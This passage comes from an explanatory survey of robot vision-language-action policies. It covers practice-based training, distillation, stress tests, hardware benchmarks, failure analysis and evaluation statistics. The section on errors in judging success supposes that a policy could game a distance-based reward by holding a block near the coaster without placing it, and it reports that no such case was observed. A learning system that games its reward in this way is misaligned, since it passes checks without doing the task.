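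Engineers then set a threshold so that roughly 40% of the new data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% counted as positive, because the policy was already reliable but slow. They add "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's prompt during training, and always use the positive label when the robot runs. These labels work like π0.7's quality labels, but apply to individual actions instead of whole runs.

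The value function learns from a mixture of human demonstrations and runs by earlier policies, so it estimates what usually happened after a similar situation. That may be worse than what a better policy could achieve from there.

Amin and colleagues compared their method with two reinforcement learning methods on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Both established methods had much lower *throughput* (successes per hour). One of them, which gives poor actions little weight instead of labelling them, reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower.

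### Results of π∗0.6

The comparisons below are between a policy trained on demonstrations and the same kind of policy after practice. The laundry test with varied clothing measured performance on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of the 11 kinds of item the policy trained on.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Throughput up 50% over two rounds |
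| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second |

Final success rates were above or near 90% on every task except varied laundry. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

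Much of the gain in throughput probably came from speed. Halving a 20% failure rate raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, which increases throughput by only an eighth at the same speed. However, Physical Intelligence says that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. If it ended above 90%, failures fell at least fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they roughly halved.

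In another experiment, the robot practised correcting one mistake. A T-shirt lay flat on the table in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or further demonstrations, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time.

The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had another robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs are better evidence of endurance than a short video, but they don't show how much practice helped, because no policy without that practice did the same work for comparison.

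### Passing practised skill to a general model

Each π∗0.6 policy specialised in one kind of task. *π0.7* tested whether a single general model could acquire these skills without practising them itself, by adding recordings of the specialists' practice to the model's training data. Researchers call this *distillation*, because one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of others.

π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists on all four tasks, and had higher throughput than they did on varied laundry and box assembly. Practice therefore doesn't have to leave engineers with a separate policy for every chore. But π0.7 also differs from π∗0.6 in its memory, prompts and other training data, so equal performance alone does not show how much the practice recordings helped.

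The researchers then trained a version without any recordings of autonomous evaluation runs. It performed worse on all four tasks, especially in throughput. A version trained with the recordings but without labels for speed, quality and mistakes also performed worse on all four. This fits the earlier laundry experiment, in which labels let the model benefit from clumsy recordings.

This is good evidence that a general model can benefit from other policies' experience. It is weaker evidence that the benefit came from the specialists' practised skill, because the first version also lacked other models' autonomous runs, including failures that show unusual situations, and had less training data. A better test would replace only the specialists' runs with the same number of recordings from unpractised policies. The experiment covers only tasks that the specialists had practised, so it doesn't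 show whether practice at one task improves performance on another.

### An independent test with a digital twin

Chen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, worked independently of Physical Intelligence but started from its openly available models, π0 and π0.5. Their tasks were to put a block on a coaster, sweep a cube into a dustpan, and insert a plug into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. All practice took place in the digital twin, while all the tests below used a physical Franka arm.

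Their method divides each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, aligning and inserting. If the robot fails, the stage where it failed gets no credit, and the earlier stages get credit based on how far the run progressed. A run that aligns the plug but inserts it only halfway into the socket earns 0.725 out of 1 for the earlier stages and 0 for insertion. Training makes actions with credit above 0.5 more likely and those below it less likely.

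The success rates below are percentages for π0.5, each from 90 rollouts across the three tasks. In the changed conditions, the tablecloth, background and lighting were different and the objects were in random positions.

| Training | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations per task | 67.8 | 52.2 |
| 100 real demonstrations per task | 78.9 | 54.4 |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task | 56.7 | 41.1 |
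| The same mixture, then practice judged only by success or failure | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| The same mixture, then practice with credit for stages | 84.4 | 72.2 |

Practice improved the policy by 28 and 31 percentage points, gains too large to attribute to chance. The advantage of giving credit for stages is less certain because the 95% intervals for the two kinds of practice overlap in the changed conditions, at 58–77% and 62–80%. An existing reinforcement learning method reached 83.3% and 70.0% when it also used the stages.

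Recording 50 more real demonstrations took an operator about two hours and raised success in the changed conditions by only 2.2 points. Programming the stages for a new task took about as long, although building a simulation of unfamiliar objects would take longer.

Chen and colleagues also used the simulator to examine what the policy had learned. They returned failed runs to earlier moments and restarted each one 16 to 32 times to find the point at which the policy's chance of success fell below half. After practice, this point came 31 steps (about three seconds) later. Practice mainly helped the policy recover from moderate errors. The chance of recovery rose by 21.3 percentage points near the original point, but by only 3.8 in runs that had already gone badly wrong. Nobody could run exactly this experiment on hardware, because no two physical resets are identical.

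### Errors in judging success

If a detector accepts a failed attempt as a success, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. The problem is worst when the policy is still poor. Suppose a detector recognises every real success but also accepts 5% of failures. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, nearly half of its apparent successes are failures. At a success rate of 90%, the share is about 0.6%.

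Chen and colleagues tested in simulation how bad labels affect practice by giving the labelling software incorrect object sizes and friction. With smaller errors, its labels agreed with the originals in 95.4% of runs, and the policy's success rate after practice fell from 79.4% to 76.8%. With larger errors, agreement fell to 82.6% and success to 71.9%. Moderate labelling errors reduced the benefit of practice but did not eliminate it.

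A detector can also reward something that is only related to success. On the physical robot in the changed conditions, average success was 60.0% when credit depended on the distance to the goal, compared with 72.2% when it depended on completed stages. In principle, a policy could exploit a distance-based score by holding the block near the coaster without putting it down. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Amin and colleagues report a physical robot learning to exploit its detector in this way. People judged the results in the π∗0.6 experiments, which makes such exploitation less likely, but the researchers did not measure how often the judges were wrong or how much their errors affected training.

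### Practice that avoids difficult states

A policy can only learn from situations that it reaches. Amin and colleagues describe exploration in their system as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly takes the actions already estimated to be best, and new solutions come from random variation or from an operator.

The plug task provides some evidence that this limits learning. A version of π0.5 trained only on 50 real demonstrations succeeded in 50% of physical tests in the changed conditions before practice and 46.7% afterwards. A version also trained on simulated demonstrations, which covered more starting positions, improved from 33% to 70%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first version practised only near its demonstrations. Another possible reason it didn't improve is that it had never trained on simulated images, so it may have performed poorly in the digital twin from the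 start. A policy with no demonstrations for the task stayed near zero because it had almost no successes to learn from.

Engineers can counter the problem by choosing where each attempt starts when they reset the scene. In the collar experiment, every attempt started from a position that was difficult for the policy. The experiment shows that practice can fix a weakness, but the engineers had to know about it first.

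### Gains outside the practised scene

Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had practised. Their figures therefore apply only to that espresso machine or packing station, and the researchers did not measure how much of the improvement would remain with a different machine. This may not matter much for a factory robot that does one job in one place.

Chen and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because practice helped at least as much with new lighting and a new tablecloth as in the original conditions. But the digital twin had already varied the positions of the objects and, slightly, of the camera, and the tests used the same arm, tasks and objects. Neither study compares practised and unpractised policies in a different room with different objects, the comparison that would matter most for a household robot.

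## How robot policies fail under stress tests and on hardware

The tests of π∗0.6 took place where the robot had practised. A stress test instead deliberately changes the conditions, ideally one at a time, so that a drop in success has a known cause. Simulators suit this well because a researcher can move the camera and keep everything else exactly the same.

### One change at a time

LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks on which several VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from 40 of its tasks and varied seven things:

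- the outside camera, which they moved up to twice as far away or up to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10°
- the pose in which the arm starts
- the wording of the instruction
- the colour, direction and shadows of the light
- the textures of the table and the room
- the quality of the images, with blur or fog
- the layout, with extra objects or the target in a new position

The table gives success rates in percent. The last row averages all ten policies in the study.

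| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image quality | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
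| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average of ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

A new camera position or starting pose cut average success from 91% to about 30%, and the other changes cut it to between 51% and 68%. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera turned by 5° but not for one moved 75° around the table.

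The result for the starting pose probably matters more in practice. Engineers can bolt a camera to a wall, but an arm rarely starts a job in exactly the same pose, and each mistake leaves it in a new one. A policy that fails from unfamiliar poses will therefore also have trouble recovering from its own errors, as the theory of compounding error describes.

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of a nearby object doesn't depend on where the outside camera is placed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs with the wrist view alone.

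Changes also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera and 39.1% with a new starting pose. If the two effects multiplied, it would succeed about 23% of the time with both changes, but the measured rate was 19.1%. Fei and colleagues found this pattern in all 15 pairs of changes they tested, although in three of them the difference could be due to chance. Many things change at once in a real kitchen, so tests of single factors probably overstate how well policies would work there.

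### Familiar movements and ignored instructions

Extra objects on the table hardly affected π0 and several other policies, but they succeeded far less often when the target was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is, and that some replay a memorised path instead of relying on visual feedback.

Pure replay of training movements can't be the whole explanation, because it would work without images, and success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black. However, black images are unlike anything in training, which could itself have caused some of the failures. A policy may use the image to recognise the scene and then repeat the movement that went with it in training.

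Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, and two further tests suggest this was because the policies made little use of it. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object tasks, and only its success on long tasks dropped significantly. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, for instance tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task.

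The likely cause is that the image alone often reveals the task, as Driess and colleagues suspected with their own robots. LIBERO's Goal tasks are an exception because they all share one scene. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object tasks but only 53.2% of Goal tasks. A policy can therefore score well on robustness to rewording because it makes little use of the instructions.

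### What later policies have repaired

Fei and colleagues tried to fix the weaknesses by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further simulated demonstrations with varied views, lighting, textures, wording and clutter. This mostly helped with the kinds of variation the new data covered. On the final benchmark of 10,030 test cases, the model's success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, after training that included camera positions 5° away from those in the test. Its success with new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

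Nine months later, *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave an average of 89.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The model, from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, combines a vision-language model with a network that predicts future video and another that outputs actions. The table compares it with two earlier policies, using the report's figures.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | iFLYTEK's model |
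|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4 | 75.8 | 84.8 |
| Starting pose | 31.9 | 79.4 | 85.5 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Light | 88.7 | 95.5 | 98.4 |
| Background | 93.3 | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| Image quality | 75.8 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 85.7 | 89.6 |

The two worst weaknesses of 2025 are now much smaller, at least in this simulator. The improvement isn't unique to iFLYTEK's model, since π0.5 already does nearly as well. The 2025 figures are therefore out of date as a measure of current VLAs.

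It is unclear whether the newer policies follow instructions. iFLYTEK's model scores 84.6% with reworded instructions, only five points above OpenVLA-OFT, which got most of its score while barely using the instruction. The blank-instruction and swapped-object tests would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for either test or for combinations of changes.

They also overstate the starting-pose test by calling it a change of "robot embodiment", because LIBERO-Plus keeps the same arm and only changes how it is bent at the start. Small leads on the benchmark mean little. Zhang and colleagues list π0 at 69.4%, whereas Fei and colleagues measured 53.6%. That gap probably comes from a difference in π0's training or setup, and it is four times as large as the lead of iFLYTEK's model over π0.5.

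### Near misses on a physical robot

A simulator can't show how a policy handles real depth sensors, cloth or zips. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a lidded pot, unzipping a laptop bag and folding shorts. The table gives average success across the four tasks.

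| Policy | Familiar objects and positions | New positions | New objects and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT, trained from scratch for each job | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

ACT matched π0 at wiping the dish until the objects moved, when its success fell from 86% to 36%. This is the sensitivity to position from LIBERO-Plus, on real hardware. π0 lost only two points, so a policy can learn to cope with moved objects. (Zhang and colleagues say they ran 50 trials per test, which can't produce some of their figures, such as 87%, so the exact rates need some caution.)

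The failures were often close to success. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then missed the grasp by less than a centimetre. Other attempts failed because the gripper opened too early and the sponge landed on the rim of the pot. In the shorts-folding task, an untidy first fold left the cloth in an unfamiliar shape and hid parts of it from the cameras, and the later movements became less accurate.

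The group sorted 180 failures by the earliest error that led to each:

| Earliest error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missed or poor grasp | 32% |
| Release at the wrong time or place | 18% |
| Drift during a long task | 15% |
| Wrong object, order or task | 10% |
| Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Movements out of step with one another | 6% |
| Misunderstood wording | 6% |

Half of the failures began with closing or opening the gripper, and about a sixth began with the instruction. But the categories overlap. A misjudged depth usually shows up as a missed grasp, so another reviewer might move many cases from the first row to the fifth. The list also combines physical and simulated runs. If every physical test had 50 trials, the success rates would mean more than 1,700 failures on hardware, so the 180 listed can only be a sample.

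### Faults outside the model

Sometimes the fault lies outside the policy. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT for a UR5e industrial arm. The models looked promising on recorded data but behaved unstably once they controlled the robot.

Hochedel and Lalonde trace much of this gap to the connections between data, model and controller. If the recordings describe each movement relative to the gripper but the controller interprets it relative to the robot's base, the model can predict every number correctly and still send the arm the wrong way. Cropping the camera image differently in training and in use shifts the position of every object. If images and joint readings are out of sync, each image is paired with the wrong pose.

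They also suspected that pauses in the demonstrations teach a model to freeze, a failure similar to the hesitation at a drawer handle that Lazzati and colleagues describe. To find the cause of a failure, they suggest training a simpler imitation policy on the same recordings. If it fails in the same way, the fault is more likely in the data or the software than in the VLA. This is one team's account of one robot, so it can't show how common such faults are, but it is a reason not to attribute every failed rollout to a lack of understanding in the model.

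### Sorting failures by cause

Longer tasks expose errors that a single grasp can't. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of household chores that can take several minutes. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the policy that won the benchmark's 2025 challenge, ten for each of 50 chores.

Failed grasps affected more chores than any other error. Many involved books and other flat objects, which the robot has to slide to the edge of a table before it can get a finger under them. In other runs, the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack, or picked up an object in each hand before turning to the closed cabinet, which left no hand free to open it.

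Six causes account for most of the failures in these studies. The last column addresses whether a model that only reads and writes text, or acts through software, can fail in the same way.

| Cause | Example on a robot | Counterpart without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The camera has moved and the gripper closes beside the object | Partial: a model can misread an image or a document |
| Instruction | Asked for tomato sauce, the robot picks up the soup | Yes |
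| Precision | The gripper is less than a centimetre off | Rare: a software agent can click just beside a button |
| Contact | A block slides off the stack on release | None |
| Memory | The robot has lost track of which steps are complete | Yes |
| Recovery | A grasp fails and the robot carries on regardless | Yes, but the failed step seldom changes what the agent can reach |

*Instruction.* When a robot policy follows a familiar pattern despite a changed instruction, it makes the same mistake as a language model that gives the original answer to an altered version of a famous riddle. Having a body doesn't cause this error, but it can make the consequences worse.

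*Precision and contact.* In a simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, π0 picked up a cube of the requested colour in 55 to 80% of attempts but never managed to stack one cube on another. It often grasped the right cube but released it at a slight angle, so it slid off. An error of a few degrees doesn't matter while the cube is in the air, but it can make the cube slide off the stack. The instruction also affected how often π0 grasped the cube, even when the first movement was the same. π0 grasped the blue cube about 75% of the time when told only to pick it up, and about 35% of the time when told to put it on the red one.

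*Memory.* A policy that receives only the current image can't know what it saw earlier. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require this memory. In one, an object passes on a conveyor and disappears, and the robot must later pick a matching one. Software agents have a similar problem when an early message drops out of their context, but they can usually write notes or reread a file, whereas a robot can't look again at an object that has left the room.

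In the sorting test by Zha and colleagues, some policies didn't recover from a failed grasp and went straight to the basket with an empty gripper. A coding agent makes a similar error if it ignores a failed command and runs the next one. But a failed grasp may knock the object over or push it out of reach, whereas a failed command often leaves the files unchanged.

Only contact failures strictly require a body, though precision failures nearly do. Together they seem to make up the largest share of failures in these tests. However, most of the policies date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger policies may have a different mix of failures.

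### Harm that a completed task can hide

A robot can also complete a task but cause damage along the way. BEHAVIOR-1K checks only the final state of the target objects, so a robot that hits the furniture, or drops a kettle before putting it where it belongs, can still get a full score. In the recordings reviewed for Rasouli and colleagues' study, collisions were common even though the scenes were not especially cluttered, and the robot almost always hit things it wasn't handling at the time.

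The benchmark's usual score is the share of goals that hold at the end. Rasouli and colleagues add two conditions to each goal:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \qquad\qquad sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

N is the number of goals, and g is 1 if a goal holds at the end and 0 if not. p becomes 0 if an object that should stand upright ends up tilted by more than 30°, and h becomes 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled an object. Suppose a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three inside but drops one on the way and leaves the door open. It has met three of the four goals, so Q is 0.75. The dropped appliance doesn't count towards sQ, so sQ is 0.5.

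A third score, seQ, also covers objects that the robot uses but doesn't have to deliver, such as a chopping board. In the paper's example, which has two such objects, a robot meets four of six goals and drops the board but not the box. It scores (4 + 1)/8, or 0.63, compared with 4/6, or 0.67, when only the goals count, so the penalty for dropping the board is small. If an undisturbed object counts as a goal met, as the example implies, a robot that never moves scores 2/8. The score is more useful for comparing two policies on the same chore than for measuring how safe either one is.

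Both new scores also treat a dropped plastic bowl the same as a dropped glass, and they leave out anything outside the task description, such as a vase by the door. Rasouli and colleagues chose this limit because a simulator can't detect every hazard. They also rejected counting collisions, the simplest alternative, because a robot has to touch the mattress to pick something up from a bed.

Researchers who test physical robots can count a task as a success only if the robot does no harm. For example, unzipping a laptop bag counted only if the bag was undamaged, and making a double espresso counted only if no coffee spilled. Researchers have to think of each kind of harm in advance, which is feasible for a robot using one espresso machine but much harder for a household robot.

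### Detecting a failure early

If a monitor could detect that a rollout was about to fail, the robot could stop first. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for a warning signal inside the policy. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks and covered part of each camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced success from 57 to 17 runs out of 100. They recorded the activity of one layer of the network at every step and fitted a linear classifier to recognise the steps just before a failure.

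They measured how well the classifier ranked the steps within failed runs. A score of 1 means the classifier rated each of the last 15 steps before the failure as more alarming than every other step, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best classifier scored 0.972. A monitor that checked only how much the chosen action varied when the image shifted slightly scored 0.496. The network's internal activity therefore carried information about the coming failure that this simple check of its actions did not detect.

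That result has several weaknesses. The classifier was fitted and tested on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar situations. Its score fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered. Software decided when each failure began by looking for a dropped object, a wrong object or stalled progress, and nobody checked its decisions. At 20 commands a second, 15 steps last three-quarters of a second, which is long enough to halt an arm but not for a person to step in.

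The bigger practical problem is false alarms. With ordinary images, the same classifier raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 ordinary runs, but one justified warning per failure would account for only 0.43 of the 3.32. Mahato and Ren also set the alarm threshold on the same runs they used to count warnings, so the average could be higher on other runs.

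How much this matters depends on what a warning triggers. In the test, the robot paused, and warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, so the pauses added little time. If each warning called an operator instead, 100 runs would produce 332 calls.

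## Measuring robot policies in simulation and on hardware

Comparing a new policy with an old one requires testing both under the same conditions, but conditions on a physical robot never stay quite the same. After each attempt a person has to put every object back, and a mug two centimetres from its old position needs a slightly different reach. Daylight moves across the table during an afternoon, gripper pads wear smooth, and a knock can turn a camera by a few degrees. LIBERO-Plus showed how sensitive policies can be to the camera's position. OpenAI's block-turning policy did much worse after researchers modified the equipment.

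Every attempt also takes up a person and a robot, so physical tests tend to be small.

### What a handful of trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts. Its long-run success rate *p* could still be well above or below 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the result reasonably well. In the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, the lower limit is the value of *p* at which 9 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

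$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.56$$

The upper limit is the value at which 9 or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, so p¹⁰ = 0.975 and *p* is 0.997. A robot that fails almost half the time could produce this result, and so could one that hardly ever fails. (The Wilson method, which several earlier intervals used, gives 60 to 98%.) More trials at the same observed rate narrow the range slowly:

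| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 56% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 63 of 70 | 80% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and the other 90%, a standard test needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Proving high reliability is even harder. Thirty successes in thirty attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 88 to 100% for the success rate, so the robot might still fail more than one time in ten.

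The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent samples of the conditions that matter. As with training recordings, a hundred attempts in one kitchen provide little evidence of how the robot will perform in another.

Publishing only the best of several results can also mislead. If a team tests five policies ten times each, and every policy has a 70% chance of succeeding on each trial, there is a 55% chance that at least one will succeed 9 or 10 times.

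### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team asked whether training on many tasks helps a robot with each single task. The team trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it for one task at a time. It compared the result with a policy of the same design that had only ever trained on that task. Each comparison on hardware went like this:

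1. The evaluator gets a picture of the starting scene. A screen lays this picture over the live camera image, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two match.
2. Every policy in the comparison runs once from that scene, in random order. The evaluator doesn't know which one is running and restores the scene after each run.
3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions that the team wrote beforehand, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
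4. The evaluator moves on to the next starting scene, until each policy has had 50 attempts at the task under each set of conditions.

The random order prevents the same policy from always being tested in afternoon light. Blinding matters because an evaluator who hopes one policy will win can place the mug a little more conveniently for it, or wait a little longer before ending its run.

Evaluators answered questions about nearly 2,700 rollouts, and other staff then checked the answers for about 27% of them. The two groups disagreed on 6.25% of all the answers, and in 2.31% of cases they disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded. Few robotics papers report how often their scorers are wrong.

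The Toyota team found that the policies with broad training did better overall, and that their advantage grew when conditions changed. A broadly trained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table beat one trained from scratch on all of them. But many individual comparisons remained inconclusive even after 50 attempts per policy. On five long tasks, including slicing an apple and installing a bicycle's brake rotor, success rates distinguished the two policies on only two, while partial credit for completed stages distinguished them on four. This is roughly what we should expect, because with 50 attempts each and success rates near 50%, the difference must be about 28 percentage points for a simple test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

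Blinding the trials also could not correct for chance differences between training runs. Each policy came from a single run, and a second run on the same data might have produced a better or worse one. After the hardware tests, the team found that its code had scaled some of the training data with the wrong constants. It did not repeat the physical trials, but it checked in simulation and found that the error made little difference under normal conditions and hurt the policy under changed ones. The team reports that data-processing choices such as scaling often matter more than changes to a model's architecture. Many of the effects it found were measurable only with more trials than robotics papers usually run, and it warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

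### RoboDojo in simulation

*RoboDojo*, from July 2026, tests policies on 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, and has people attempt the same tasks by teleoperation. In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained 30 policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks. The other eight tasks, which they call "open", have no demonstrations, but the skills they need appear elsewhere in the training data. For most policies, the researchers trained three versions with different random seeds and gave each version 50 attempts per task, so their results reflect some of the variation between training runs that the Toyota trials left out.

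Three expert teleoperators controlled the simulated arms through a virtual-reality headset, with the same time limits and rules for success. The table gives success rates in percent, and the "best policy" varies by row.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Best policy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (half the attempts in altered scenes) | 12 | 9.3 | 87.8 |
| Precision, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 8 | 12.0 | 64.0 |
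| Long tasks, such as sorting many objects | 8 | 14.9 | 74.3 |
| Memory | 6 | 12.1 | 74.3 |
| Open | 8 | 1.7 | 79.8 |
| Average of the five kinds | 42 | 8.8 | 76.0 |

A VLA called Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the best average, and π0.5 reached 6.9%. The experts had each practised for more than 1,000 hours and had helped to build the dataset, so an ordinary person would not match their 76%. Their result does show that most of the tasks can be completed with the simulated robot and controls within the time limits.

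Scores that give partial credit make the policies look somewhat better than completion rates do. On long tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 25.7 out of 100 but finished only 14.9% of its attempts. In the precision tasks, many policies failed to line up a key but made the insertion movement anyway.

### The effect of randomised scenes

Chen and colleagues ran half of the attempts at the 12 generalisation tasks in the standard scene. In the other half, they changed the background, the lighting and the objects the robot had to handle, and added up to 25 irrelevant objects to the table. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

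| Policy | Standard scene | Randomised scene | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22.0 | 1.6 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.3 | 7.0 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 72% |
| X-VLA | 17.9 | 3.0 | 83% |
| π0 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 90% |

In randomised scenes, every policy that had scored more than 1 point in the standard scene lost at least two-thirds of its score. The overall winner did worse in these scenes than several policies ranked below it. Spatial Forcing, which adds training in three-dimensional geometry to π0.5, kept the most points, but only 7 out of 100.

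The training data explain part of the collapse. Only 100 of the 3,500 demonstrations took place in randomised scenes, and those showed simple picking and placing instead of the tasks in the test. The result therefore measures how well these policies generalise from demonstrations in one fixed scene. They might not fail after training on varied scenes, and Fei and colleagues' experiment with LIBERO-Plus suggests that more varied demonstrations would recover some of the lost performance.

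### RoboDojo on hardware

The physical tests used three models of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each, including inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and taking LEGO apart. Ten policies each trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task ten times, for a total of 180 attempts per policy. As at Toyota, evaluators reset each scene by matching it to an overlaid picture. Three people scored every recording without knowing which policy it showed. With this setup, one policy's 180 attempts took 202 minutes, or just over a minute each, including the reset.

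The best policy was π0.5, at 12.8%. Human teleoperators, again experts who had helped record the demonstrations, succeeded 100% of the time on every task, so the robots were capable of all of this work.

π0.5's average hides large differences between the robots (13.3%, 21.7% and 3.3%) and even larger ones between tasks. Of its 23 successes, 11 came from stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. InternVLA-A1, in second place at 7.2%, got 11 of its 13 successes from the same two tasks. A simple test that treats all attempts as independent would produce a gap as large as the one between these two policies about 8% of the time by chance. If Chen and colleagues had happened to choose different tasks, the order might have changed too.

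Across three repeats of the whole physical test, the overall success rates of three of the policies each had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results for individual tasks varied more, as expected with ten attempts per task.

All ten policies were also in the simulated test, so the two rankings can be compared. The ranks here use average scores with partial credit because several policies have tied success rates on hardware.

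| Policy | Simulation: score (rank) | Hardware: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 (1) | 22.9 (1) |
| X-VLA | 10.1 (2) | 7.6 (5) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 (3) | 7.9 (4) |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 (4) | 4.1 (8) |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 (5) | 9.0 (3) |
| π0 | 3.5 (6) | 5.8 (7) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.9 (7) | 5.9 (6) |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 (8) | 12.0 (2) |
| DM0 | 0.5 (9) | 0.0 (10) |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 (10) | 1.6 (9) |

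Spearman's rank correlation between the simulated and physical rankings is about 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. π0.5 comes first in both, and the same two policies take the last two places, though in a different order. The order of the policies in between also differs. The simulated and physical tests use different tasks and, for two of the three robots, different arms. A policy can therefore change rank because the simulated physics is wrong or because it is good at a particular task, such as stacking bowls, and this comparison doesn't show which.

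Tests on hardware also revealed a kind of failure that only lowers a policy's score in simulation. DM0 sent such unstable commands that its robot moved erratically and needed close supervision.

### Checking a simulator against a robot

To find out whether a simulator can stand in for hardware, researchers need to run the same policies on the same tasks in both. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (*REALM*, 2025) did this for a simulated copy of the Franka arm and cameras that many laboratories use. They first replayed recorded commands and adjusted 14 settings, for friction and inertia in the arm's seven joints, until the simulated arm followed the same path as the real one. Then they recreated a scene from their laboratory in simulation and ran three VLAs on seven tasks in both versions. They also varied five conditions, giving nearly 800 pairs of rollouts.

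They report two measures of agreement. The first is Pearson's correlation, *r*, which is 1 if the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones. The second, *mean maximum rank violation*, measures how badly the simulator can mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. If R is a policy's real score and S its simulated score, then for N policies

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

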